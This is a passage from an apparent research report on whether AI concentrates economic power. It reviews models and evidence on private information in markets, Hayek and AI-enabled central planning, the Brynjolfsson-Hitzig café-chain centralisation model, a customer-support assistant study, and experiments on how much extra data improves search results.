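The profit from trading on private information is proportional to the amount invested. In the share example, a trader with $100,000 gains $10,000, while a trader with $1,000 gains $100. Hirshleifer noted that an inventor who acts alone may have too little wealth to profit much. Selling the information would avoid this limit, but Arrow's paradox makes this difficult.

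Hirshleifer's historical example is Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and then spent years trying, mostly without success, to stop people copying it. Whitney was the first to know that cotton was about to become much cheaper to process, so he could in principle have bought land suited to cotton or sites along the routes it would travel. But many other things affect the price of cotton, so he couldn't be sure that prices would move as expected, and no market let him insure against all those risks. Hirshleifer concluded that such speculative profits might overpay an inventor or fall far short, because the size of the price movements has no fixed relation to how useful the invention is.

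### Why somebody must profit from costly information

If share prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would pay to investigate. But if nobody investigated, prices would reflect none of that information, and the first person to investigate would make money. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, modeled this contradiction and found that prices can reveal only part of what informed traders know.

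Traders in the model choose between a safe asset and a risky one. They can pay to learn part of the risky asset's return, but the rest is chance. Those who pay buy more when the news is good, which pushes up the price. The others know that high prices tend to go with good news, but they cannot infer the news exactly, because the number of shares on offer also varies at random and a price may be high merely because shares are scarce. If the supply of shares did not vary at random, they could infer the news exactly from the price, and the market would have no equilibrium.

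Traders go on buying the information until it is no longer worth the cost. At that point, if some traders are informed and some are not, the following holds:

uninformed forecast variance ÷ informed forecast variance = e^(2ac)

Here c is the cost of the information and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a times c is 0.1, the uninformed traders' forecast errors have about 22% more variance than the informed traders'. If AI cuts the cost by 90%, the difference falls to about 2%. Cheaper analysis thus shrinks the advantage of the traders who do it. Once the cost is low enough, though still above zero, every trader becomes informed. They then all hold the same beliefs and, in this model, have no reason to trade with one another.

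Grossman and Stiglitz show that, unlike cheaper information, nearly perfect information at an unchanged cost pushes the informed share of traders towards zero, because a few very confident traders are enough to make the price reveal what they know. When the supply of shares becomes more random, by contrast, more traders become informed, just enough to leave the price as informative as before.

The model supports the first half of Dantuluri's forecast. Any trader in the model can buy the information, so informed traders end up no better off, after paying, than uninformed ones. The model cannot be used to test the second half, because it includes no record that only one trader can obtain. The owner of such a record is in the same position as the sole trader in the share example, though large trades would reveal some of the information.

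### What cheaper analysis has done in finance

Investors' computers have become much faster since 1980, so finance offers a partial test of what happens when analysis becomes cheap. In *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms*, Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2018) asked whether faster computing could help explain why large American firms have grown at the expense of small ones. Over about three decades, the share of employment at firms with fewer than 100 workers fell from 40% to 35%, and the top 5% of firms raised their share of revenue from 57% to 67%.

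In Begenau and colleagues' model, investors divide a limited amount of processing power among firms. The more they learn about a firm, the less risky its shares look and the more they will pay for them, which makes it cheaper for the firm to raise money and expand. A small firm has a short history, so investors can learn little about it however much processing power they have. The paper simulates one large and one small firm from 1980 to 2030, with processing power growing by 36.8% a year, in line with processor speeds. The large firm's cost of capital, the discount that investors demand for bearing risk, fell from about 50% of earnings per share to nearly 1%. The small firm benefited later, once it had built up enough history, and the two then converged.

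They also switched off parts of the model to see which mattered. With processing power held at its 1985 level, the large firm's growth slowed steadily instead of accelerating. Small firms with unlimited data histories caught up quickly. This fits claim C, since better machines helped most where records were abundant. But the result shows only that the mechanism could matter. Begenau and colleagues chose the limits on small firms' data to give the mechanism a chance to produce a meaningful effect, and the simulated firms are worth at most about $12 million.

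The simulated advantage also differs from the one Dantuluri predicts. In the simulation, investors learn about the large firm from earnings statements and similar records, many of them public, and the firm gains because outsiders understand it better. Its public records therefore benefit the firm even if no investor can beat the market by reading them.

*Where Has All the Data Gone?* (Farboodi, Matray and colleagues, 2022) measures how much investors have learned about different firms. It starts with how well share prices predict firms' later earnings, then uses a model to remove the effects of growth and volatility on that relationship. Over 50 years, the amount of data behind investors' decisions grew markedly for large, fast-growing firms and stagnated for most others. An early version, *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?* (Farboodi, Matray and Veldkamp, 2018), attributed most of the improvement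 in how well S&P 500 share prices predict earnings to the firms in the index having become larger.

Farboodi and colleagues attribute the divergence to the size of investors' holdings. If analysing a firm improves an investor's return by 1%, the analysis is worth $100,000 on a $10 million holding and $500 on a $50,000 holding. As big firms grew, learning about them became more valuable, so investors used their extra processing power to study them. Information can therefore be public for decades without anyone analysing it closely. An AI that cut the cost of studying a firm from $1,000 to $10 would make the $50,000 holding worth analysing too, which could reverse the pattern. The data cannot show whether this will happen, because for most of the 50 years investors did not have language models that could read documents. Neither study measured investors' trading profits, so neither directly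 tests whether exclusive information is profitable.

### The case for capital

Easier analysis could also make money, rather than information, the scarce input. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) start, like Arrow, from the ease of copying information. People who produce information have earned a living only because copyright, secrecy or the difficulty of drawing insights from many documents slowed its copying or use. AI removes much of that difficulty. Vincent and colleagues expect producers to respond with more secrecy or less investment, and to depend more on governments for money.

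If everyone can analyse public information, they argue, the benefits will go to those with the most capital to act on it. Suppose a journal publishes a battery-making method that would save $300 million a year but requires a $1 billion factory. If fifty firms can each raise $1 billion, they will compete until most of the saving reaches buyers. If only one can, it will keep much of the saving, even though the method is public.

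Vincent and colleagues fear a feedback loop, which they call a "capital singularity", in which investors find that pooling their money and handing decisions to a few people or AI systems gives the best returns. They acknowledge that the historical evidence on whether larger pools of capital earn more is mixed, but predict that AI will give larger pools the advantage. They argue for this without a formal model or data.

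#### Bargaining as a group

Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users bargain as groups with AI companies. A trusted organisation would hold its members' information and negotiate how a company may use it and what the company must report and pay. Members would then have a third option besides keeping their information secret or making it free to all. Vincent and colleagues also want regulators to state that such groups do not break competition law, and researchers to develop better ways of measuring how much a dataset contributes to an AI system.

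Acemoglu and colleagues' model of data externalities gives this some support. Ann and Ben, whose separate sales left both worse off, would have refused to sell if they had decided together. But collective refusal is harder for a group of two thousand people. Any member can do better by selling separately while the others hold out, and a company may learn most of what it needs from people who never joined. A group strong enough to overcome these problems could itself overcharge, and Vincent and colleagues concede that a cartel of workers would also be unhealthy for markets.

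#### When money can buy skill

A broader argument for capital, which here includes factories and data centres as well as money, rests on AI replacing labour. Money is currently hard to turn into talent because outstanding people are rare, outsiders struggle to recognise them, and many care more about their own projects than about a higher salary. Once an AI system can do the work of an outstanding researcher, its owner can run thousands of copies, and anyone who can pay for the chips can have such a workforce. Money would then produce results more reliably, and people whose bargaining power came from their work would lose much of it.

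Cheap analysis threatens skilled people more than it threatens the owners of records, because a thousand copies of an excellent geneticist would still lack Myriad's patient histories.

### Assumptions that separate the two forecasts

Both forecasts assume that AI will make analysis cheap. They differ first over how many firms can afford to act on public knowledge, as in the battery example. In share trading, any investor with spare money can buy the same share, so nobody earns much from public news. In chipmaking or drug development, where a single project may cost billions, far fewer firms can act, and the case for capital as the source of advantage is stronger.

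They also differ over whether information or money is scarcer when an investor needs both to profit. Suppose a record would let an investor gain 10% on $10 million, but only if no other investor has it. If five investors compete for it, the owner can charge nearly the full $1 million gain. If five people own equivalent records and only one investor has $10 million, the price falls close to the cost of handing a record over. The finance studies suggest that information and capital reinforce each other. Farboodi and colleagues found that data are worth more to investors who can place larger bets, and in Begenau and colleagues' simulation, better data made capital cheaper.

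The remaining disagreement is over whether money can recreate secret information. A company that has secretly measured an alloy's melting point, a discovery in Hirshleifer's sense, has an advantage only until a competitor pays for the same experiment, and AI systems that can run experiments would make that cheaper. If most valuable secrets are of this kind, the owners of capital can pay to reproduce them. Records of past events, such as Myriad's, are harder to replace, because a competitor must either persuade others to share theirs or collect new ones and wait for the results.

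## Economic models of who makes decisions when local knowledge can be copied

Myriad and Equifax held recorded information, but much of what a business needs to know is still in its employees' heads. If AI can copy that knowledge, the right to make decisions may move to head office, which is a form of power that claim D covers. Economists have argued since the 1920s about how much a central office can know, at first in debates about whole national economies.

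### Hayek and the dispute over central planning

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not use its resources efficiently. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody trades them, so they have no market price and planners cannot tell which uses are wasteful. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself.

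Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central board could ever have enough information to plan an economy. He accepted that a well-chosen panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses have just come up for sale. The economy benefits from what such people know only if they make, or help to make, the decisions that depend on it.

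Hayek thought that statistics could not convey this knowledge to a central planner, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter. A planner might learn that a town has forty tonnes of flour without learning that half of it is damp. Circumstances also keep changing, so reports can go out of date. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which draws on Hayek, treats reaction time as a separate obstacle, because even a planner who receives every report may receive it too late.

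People on the spot still need some news from elsewhere, and Hayek argued that prices supply it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and people everywhere use less of it, though most never learn why. Later economists formalised part of this argument. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) cites a proof by Mount and Reiter that no system can reach efficient outcomes with less information than a competitive market uses, and one by Jordan that no other system can do so with as little. These results matter less if AI makes information very easy to send and process. They also concern messages that people can write down, whereas much of Hayek's local knowledge is hard to put into words.

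Lange later proposed solving the planner's equations on an electronic computer, a reply that Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) quotes in a discussion of AI. Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that current proposals for planning by AI repeat the Lange–Lerner model. A computer can solve the equations, but Hayek's objection was that a central office could not obtain the data that go into them. AI would meet that objection only if it also let the office obtain those data.

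### Two café managers and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI does change this, and they study the consequences inside firms. Hitzig, who listed OpenAI among her affiliations when she presented the work, began with the organisational design rule that a firm should keep knowledge and decision-making in the same place. It can do so by leaving the decision with the person who knows, or by moving the knowledge to the person who decides.

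The model has two local managers and a headquarters, which could be the managers of two cafés and the head office of their chain. Whoever owns a café's equipment decides how to use it. Each party invests effort, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. The three bargain over the money after the business has earned it. Each party supplies all of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit, so all three invest too little. Owning equipment strengthens a party's bargaining position and so encourages it to invest.

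The model divides the money according to the Shapley value, a standard rule that pays each party the average of what it would add by joining the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of them, a manager joins before headquarters and can rely only on what she owns, because the model does not let the managers team up without headquarters. In one order she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the other two she joins last.

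Two numbers then determine who should own the equipment:

- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordination, or how many times more a manager's extra effort adds when headquarters directs both cafés' equipment and not just hers.
- α (alpha) is local autonomy, or the fraction of that effort's value she could realise without headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour a week spent learning local tastes adds $60 when the manager works with headquarters and her own café's equipment, but $12 if she works alone, so that α is 0.2. If she owns the equipment, she expects one-sixth of $60 plus half of $12, or $16. If headquarters owns it, the hour adds nothing without headquarters, but headquarters can run the two cafés together, so she expects one-sixth of $60 × λ, or $10 × λ. She also gets a third of what the hour adds when all three work together, which is the same whoever owns the equipment.

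Headquarters' ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ is above 1.6. The general condition is:

λ > 1 + 3α

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that central ownership produces a larger total surplus whenever this condition holds, but it can also do so when the condition fails. If λ is 1.5, the manager's incentive falls from $16 to $15, but headquarters has more reason to invest when it owns the equipment, and its extra effort may more than make up the difference. A λ below 1.6 therefore doesn't show that the managers should keep control.

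Coordination can be valuable because one café's spare stock or staff can cover another's shortage, and a central office makes this simpler. By Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's count, ten cafés need 90 links to deal directly with one another, but only 10 if each deals only with headquarters.

### Knowledge that only the manager has

In the model, Hayek's argument corresponds to the case where each café's equipment is useless without its manager's knowledge, which she cannot pass on. Even if headquarters owns the other café's ovens, they add nothing to its partnership with the first manager unless the other manager also takes part. That partnership therefore produces no gain from coordination, and the first manager expects $10 from her extra hour if headquarters owns her café's equipment and $16 if she owns it. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that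 managers should own the equipment in this case, however large λ is.

| Who owns the café's equipment | Manager's gain if only she has the knowledge | Manager's gain if headquarters can acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | $16 | $16 |
| Headquarters, λ = 1.5 | $10 | $15 |
| Headquarters, λ = 2 | $10 | $20 |

AI moves a firm from the middle column to the last one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways it can do this: making old paper records searchable, learning tacit skills from recordings of experts at work, and finding patterns that no person could have listed, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. Once headquarters can obtain a café's knowledge along with its ovens, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

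### How many cafés headquarters can follow

A central office may have all the records and still lack the time to read them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N managers and let headquarters process only K of their cafés. Coordination gains arise only in those K cafés. If all the cafés are alike, central ownership of the whole chain produces a larger surplus when:

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

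With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, the threshold falls steeply as headquarters' capacity grows.

| Cafés headquarters can process, out of 10 | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

If coordination doubles the value of a manager's effort, the condition holds once headquarters can process seven of the ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is raising K quickly, because models can now read hundreds of pages or more at once and search far larger collections for relevant records. The fraction of cafés that headquarters can follow matters much more than their number. A chain of 100 whose headquarters can follow 20 has a threshold of 6.0, close to the 6.2 for two out of ten. A chain that grows faster than its central systems improve therefore moves away from the point at which central control becomes worthwhile.

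This condition is also sufficient but not necessary, and here the gap between the two may be wide. The threshold of 6.2 comes from comparing a headquarters that owns all ten cafés with one that owns none. If headquarters owns all ten but can follow only two, the other eight managers lose their fallback and gain nothing from coordination. The chain would do better to own just two, which in the model beats owning none once λ exceeds 1.24. So as AI improves, a firm may well centralise a few units or a few kinds of decision at a time, long before it nears any threshold for centralising the whole firm.

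### What the conditions leave out

The model treats all cafés as alike and applies the same λ to any combination of them. In a real chain, coordinating flour deliveries might save a lot and coordinating menus might lose customers, so headquarters would want to control deliveries and let each café choose its menu. The model cannot represent this division because it gives each café a single owner.

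The model also treats knowledge as something with a single owner, like an oven. But knowledge is nonrival, so a manager still knows her methods after headquarters copies them, and she could leave and open a competing café. The parties also choose an ownership arrangement cooperatively, so no manager in the model refuses to hand over what she knows or demands payment for it.

In the table above, the manager works harder under central ownership at λ = 2 than when she owns the café herself, because her effort is worth more in a coordinated chain and she bargains for a share of the gain. A manager on a fixed salary, whom headquarters could easily replace, would get no such share. Central ownership would then weaken her incentive to work, and the firm would have to rely on extra effort from headquarters to compensate.

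#### Slanted reports and shared mistakes

A manager who wants more stock may exaggerate local demand. Economists have studied this problem for decades, and *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) cites some of the work, including Dessein's analysis of delegation as an alternative to relying on an interested party's reports. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model does not include such misreporting. AI would remove part of the problem, since a till records sales regardless of what the manager says, but headquarters would still depend on her for information the till doesn't record, such as a rumour that the factory across the road is about to close.

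*A Theory of Information Architecture* adds a trade-off that a single capacity number K leaves out. A central office that waits for reports from more places gets broader information, but that information is older by the time it is complete.

Headquarters can also make the same mistake in every café. Suppose ten managers each misjudge tomorrow's sales by about $100, independently of one another. Their errors partly cancel, so the chain's total error is typically about $316. If headquarters instead misjudges every café by $50 in the same direction, the total error is $500. A chain that could move stock between cafés overnight might prefer the less accurate managers, because its total error would matter more than the error at each café.

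Finally, the surplus in the model belongs to the managers and headquarters. Two competing chains could increase this surplus at their customers' expense by merging and raising prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use "efficient" to mean efficient for the firm, and their conditions for efficient centralisation do not rule out gains from market power.

### Knowledge that moves away from headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that AI could also give local managers headquarters' knowledge, making independence feasible where it had not been. They expect gains from coordination to outweigh this effect wherever units depend heavily on one another. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their chapter, Goldfarb gives more weight to the possibility of independence. He points out that in a café franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, which understands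 marketing and supply chains, while the local work follows a written manual. An independent restaurant owner with a capable AI system could forecast demand and manage stock in ways that used to require a large company.

If AI raises what a manager can achieve on her own from 20% to 60% of what she can achieve with headquarters, the two-manager threshold for λ rises from 1.6 to 2.8. Whether AI centralises a firm therefore depends on whether it raises α faster than it raises λ and K, and the model takes all three as given.

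*The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI reduces the cost of monitoring and reporting inside a company, which favours larger companies, but also the cost of dealing with outside suppliers, which favours smaller ones. A café could buy its forecasts from a specialist and remain independent. In *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025), chatbots reduce the advantage of knowing answers that other people lack. That would reduce the value of headquarters' general expertise as well as a manager's, but not the value of a chain's private sales records, which public chatbots can't access.

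Goldfarb's argument requires AI to spread widely, and the evidence on that is mixed. He cites a finding that 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026). They found that more than half of the executives' firms had invested in AI, but many smaller firms were only beginning to. Individuals may have AI tools before small businesses have reorganised to use them.

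### Where local decisions may survive

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. Machine-learning systems do worse on rare cases than common ones because they have fewer examples, and radiologists still have an advantage with unusual scans. Distance also matters when decisions are urgent. A rover on Mars cannot wait minutes for instructions from Earth, and traders put their computers next to the exchange to save milliseconds. Merger control, privacy law and professional licensing can block centralisation even where it would be profitable, and people may want a human judge or pilot for certain decisions.

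They expect such cases to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves. This forecast follows from their premise that AI will eventually do all the cognitive work humans do. They also acknowledge that local decision-makers may do better during periods of upheaval, when reacting quickly to local news is most valuable, and the spread of powerful AI might well be such a period.

Acemoglu (2023), one of the economists who modelled data externalities, is more doubtful about central control. He calls it "a very big if" that AI could do all the calculation and data collection that markets do. Hayek was concerned with knowledge that cannot enter statistics, and with adapting to change, which requires people to create new information. A language model trained on what people have written may not help much with either.

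Even an all-knowing planner would worry Acemoglu, because a central authority can use good information for bad ends. He points to the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, when Stalin had sufficient information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's managers can at least bargain with headquarters, and Stalin's farmers had no such protection. (Autocrats also struggle to get honest information, a separate problem.)

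Acemoglu's other concern is that AI may centralise information without any planner. In 2023 he saw Alphabet and Microsoft leading the technology and imagined much of humanity getting its information from one model. In reply to a similar worry, Goldfarb says that competition between several models, including open ones, would limit what any developer could do. Acemoglu concludes that regulation may be needed to keep decisions decentralised, whereas Hayek's followers have long used Hayek's argument to oppose regulation.

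### Evidence from shops

Retailers began moving decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan," co-founder Debbi Fields said, "not to plan." Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987 and by 1991 was generating each store's replenishment orders automatically. Staff at headquarters chose what each store would stock and how much of it.

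Both companies did what the model predicts when records become easy to transmit and demand becomes easy to forecast. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig chose them as illustrations, and such examples are less likely to include chains that tried the same thing and gave it up.

Their broader evidence is about market concentration. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of retail sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees had more than half of American retail sales in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the average share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

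These figures show that big firms have grown, but not whether headquarters have taken decisions from local managers. A large chain may still let its store managers order their own stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research that attributes most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to chains opening in new places. If a chain replaces an independent grocer in each of a hundred towns, the national share of the largest firms rises, but shoppers in each town have as many grocers as before.

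Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite studies that link concentration to information technology. Firms that spend more on IT grow larger, more in sales than in staff, and large investments in software tend to precede gains in market share. This timing makes it less likely that firms buy software only after they have grown. But a company that expects to expand may buy software in preparation, and a good manager may cause both the investment and the growth. The studies also don't cover the AI systems in question, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

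### Copying know-how from the best support workers

The model's central premise is that AI can transfer tacit knowledge from one person to another. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, observed this among 5,172 customer-support workers at a large American software company. The workers, mostly in the Philippines, used text chat to answer technical questions from small-business owners in the United States.

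An outside AI company supplied an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on the client's past chats, giving extra weight to those by top performers. This training let the assistant pass on know-how from the client's own staff, and may also have given some of it to the supplier. The assistant monitored each conversation and suggested replies, which workers could edit or ignore.

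The company introduced the assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two trainers were available, so people on the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used about 3 million chats to compare how workers' results changed after they received the assistant with changes among workers who didn't yet have it. Managers chose who went first, so the comparison could overstate the benefit if they favoured their strongest staff. Estimates based on when each worker's team started showed much the same gains in speed, as did a small randomised pilot.

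On average, workers resolved 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% rise from a base of about 2. The gains depended heavily on skill:

| Group | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|
| Least skilled fifth | 36% more problems resolved per hour |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change in problems resolved per hour; small falls in the share of problems solved and in customer satisfaction |
| New workers | After two months, as productive as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant |

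This is what we would expect if the assistant was passing the best workers' habits on to less skilled workers. In the chats, less skilled workers also seemed to be starting to write more like skilled ones.

Workers appear to have learned some of the know-how. When software failures stopped the assistant from offering suggestions, people who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The gain was mostly among those who had followed its advice closely. These estimates are imprecise because failures were rare.

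The assistant's results are also relevant to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's point about rare cases. It shortened chats on the most common topics by about 10%, on moderately rare ones by 14% and on the rarest by 11%, and it made no suggestions when it had too few examples. At this company, at least, the benefit fell only modestly on the rarest problems.

The assistant spread know-how from good workers to weaker ones without moving decisions to headquarters. The weaker workers kept the final say and followed only about 38% of the suggestions. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, points the same way. Workers with an AI assistant replied faster and took a larger part in the conversation, including its later stages, when the assistant was no longer active.

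Workers who keep the final say can still lose bargaining power, because a company that can bring a recruit up to standard in two months depends less on its veterans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they could not tell whether top performers gained or lost from a tool trained on their chats. They also noticed that top performers followed the tool's suggestions more and more, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their work. If the best workers stop devising their own answers, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from.

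Neither customer-service study tracked who had the authority to set prices, order stock or grant refunds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to later research whether firms that adopt AI then centralise such decisions. A researcher could answer this with records of who was allowed to approve what before and after each firm adopted AI, ideally from firms where some branches got the system earlier for reasons unrelated to their performance.

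## Experiments on how much extra data helps

Claim A, that more data give better products or decisions, is the easiest of the four to test. A researcher can vary how much data a system uses, hold everything else constant and measure how much the results improve. Few companies let outsiders do this, so the evidence comes from a small number of cases: Amazon's sales forecasts, several search engines, a Chinese shopping site and a European privacy law that made some data unavailable. Most of the studies found the diminishing returns that economic theory predicts, but they differ on how soon the returns become too small to matter.

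### Longer histories and wider catalogues

A retailer that forecasts demand can add data in two ways. It can record the sales of one kind of shoe for longer, or it can record the sales of more kinds of shoe. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, compared the two with Amazon's own sales records. Statistical theory suggested that forecast errors would shrink in proportion to:

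1/√N + 1/√T

N is the number of products and T is the number of periods a product has been on sale. If a shoe's history grows from 25 weeks to 100, the second term falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Halving it again requires 400 weeks of history in total.

Amazon's forecasts for a product improved as its history lengthened, but by less with each added period. Adding products to a category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. This suggests that a shop that stocks fifty kinds of shoe could forecast sales of each one about as well as a shop that stocks five thousand, provided it had sold each for as long and to as many people. But Amazon has more customers than most shops, and a week's sales to a million people are a steadier guide to the next week than sales to a thousand. The study measured the effects of adding products and weeks, but not the effect of adding customers.

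Bajari and colleagues also found that Amazon's forecasts improved over the years even after controlling for both kinds of data. They attributed this to new models and better technology, which a competitor might be able to match without Amazon's records.

### Common and rare searches

A search engine learns from clicks. If a thousand people type "tax return deadline" and most of them skip the first two links and choose the third, the engine can move the third link to the top. When a phrase has never been typed before, the engine has no clicks to learn from and must rely on the words in the phrase, the contents of web pages and its records of similar phrases. So the value of more data depends on the mix of common and rare searches.

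In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) measured how much user data helps search results at Cliqz, a small privacy-minded search engine in Munich. They sorted all the search queries from one week in April 2020 by popularity.

| Group of queries | Share of distinct queries | Average searches per query that week | Share of all searches |
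|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Second | 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Third | 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Least popular | 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

The bottom two groups, which Klein and colleagues call rare, made up 74% of searches. But whether a query is rare depends on the search engine and the period measured. A phrase that Cliqz received once in a week might reach Google hundreds of times. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* that 38.7% of searches on Microsoft's Bing over a year were for phrases that people had entered fewer than 100 times.

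#### Cutting one search engine's data

Earlier studies compared popular queries with unpopular ones, which may differ in difficulty as well as in data. Cliqz agreed to an experiment that avoids this problem by varying the data for the same queries. It took 5,000 queries, 1,000 from each group, and used the same algorithm to produce results at 12 levels of data, from everything it had down to 0.1%. To imitate a firm with less data, it reduced the number of past clicks on each link in proportion, rounding down to a whole number. A link with ten past clicks kept five at the 50% level and one at the 10% level, and disappeared from the record at 1%.

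For 493 of the queries, two research assistants and several hundred online workers rated the top five results on a seven-point scale. About four people rated each list, without knowing which search engine had produced it. For the three more popular groups of queries, quality rose until Cliqz was using about 20% of its data and then levelled off. For the two rare groups, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data. The overlap between Cliqz's top five results and Google's followed the same pattern. Even for the most popular queries, where raters liked both engines' results equally, the overlap levelled off at about 65% because many questions have more than one good set of answers.

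Klein and colleagues regard their estimates as cautious, because a real firm with less data would also have trained a worse algorithm and had noisier click counts. But for rare queries, the rounding overstates the effect of losing data. A link with a single past click disappears at the 90% level, whereas randomly deleting a tenth of the records would remove it only one time in ten. The procedure therefore removes more data from rare queries than the percentages suggest, which may explain part of the steep rise near 100%.

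The raters also scored Google and Bing on the same queries. All three engines did about equally well on popular queries. On rare ones, Google's quality dropped slightly and Cliqz's dropped a great deal. Google's algorithm may be better at rare queries, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of data from that of engineering. The experiment shows that data account for at least some of the gap, but not how much of it Cliqz could have closed with Google's records. Cliqz announced shortly afterwards that it was going out of business.

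### What a large search engine would gain

Bing was in a stronger position than Cliqz, since it already had millions of users. To find out how much Google's data would help Bing, Allcott and colleagues took 43,991 phrases that had not appeared in Bing's records for a year and tracked how results improved as people began to search for them. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

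Plotting clicks against the number of past searches would be misleading, because clicks can fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the results. When a story breaks, for example, the first people to search for it click eagerly, while later ones may only want to check a date. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only the improvement that came through changes in the ranking, assuming that extra data can affect clicks only by changing which results users see and in what order.

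Allcott and colleagues found that the click-through rate rises logarithmically with data, so each doubling of the data adds about the same amount. With all of Google's click and query data, Bing's rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, a relative gain of 5% to 6%. If Google had ten times as much data as Bing, each doubling would add about 0.4 percentage points. The researchers call this part of their work speculative because it needs strong assumptions. It also leaves out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of a web index over more users.

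*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, by Lei, Chen and Sen, reports an experiment at a smaller search engine in China that used a feed from the market leader, along with its own records, to suggest searches. When the engine cut off the feed for a random group of users, clicks on its suggestions fell by 4.6%, according to working-paper figures quoted by Klein and colleagues. Unlike Cliqz's algorithm, this engine's algorithm adjusted to the loss, so the figure is closer to what a firm would experience in practice. However, the feed may have reflected the market leader's engineering as well as its data.

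### Old records and personal records

European regulators also created a test of whether it matters how long search engines keep records. In April 2008 an advisory group to the European Commission urged search engines to keep their logs for less time. Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut its from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) used data on British internet users to see whether results got worse. They assumed that people who don't find an answer tend to search again, so they measured how often people left one search engine for another search page, and compared the engine that had changed its policy with the ones that had not.

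Repeat searching did not rise detectably after either change, or fall detectably when Yahoo went back to keeping data for 18 months in April 2011. But the estimates vary in precision. The average search page in the sample received 0.85% of the clicks leaving an engine. In the shortest comparison, the Bing estimate is consistent with a rise of at most about 0.03 of a percentage point, or 3% of that average, while the Yahoo estimate is consistent with a rise of up to about a quarter of the average. Over six months, the Bing estimate is as imprecise as Yahoo's.

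The policies also removed less data than their names suggest. Microsoft said it would delete the internet addresses attached to old searches, and the changes generally aimed to make records anonymous. An engine could comply and still know that most people who typed a phrase had clicked the third link. If engines kept that information, the study tested the value of knowing who had searched several months earlier, rather than the value of old clicks. Yahoo's stated reason for reversing its policy fits this reading, since it said it needed longer records to personalise services such as shopping recommendations and news pages. Chiou and Tucker add that neither firm was the market leader, and that Yahoo's reversal left little time for slower effects to appear.

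*Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) uses Yahoo's search logs and finds that results improved as data accumulated, and improved faster when Yahoo could follow individual users. Suppose ten people search for "jaguar", and five click on a car and five on an animal. The totals don't help the engine rank the two results, but if it knows that the five who chose the car had been reading car reviews, it can serve the next reader of car reviews better. In this way, learning about individual users and learning across users can reinforce each other. The study is observational, so it provides weaker evidence of cause than the Cliqz experiment.

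### Why people stay with Google

Even a large gain in quality brings a firm few customers if people don't notice it. Allcott and colleagues recruited American internet users in spring 2024, installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and randomly assigned them different offers. The final sample had 1,461 people who used Chrome or Edge on a computer, nearly all of whom used Google at the start.

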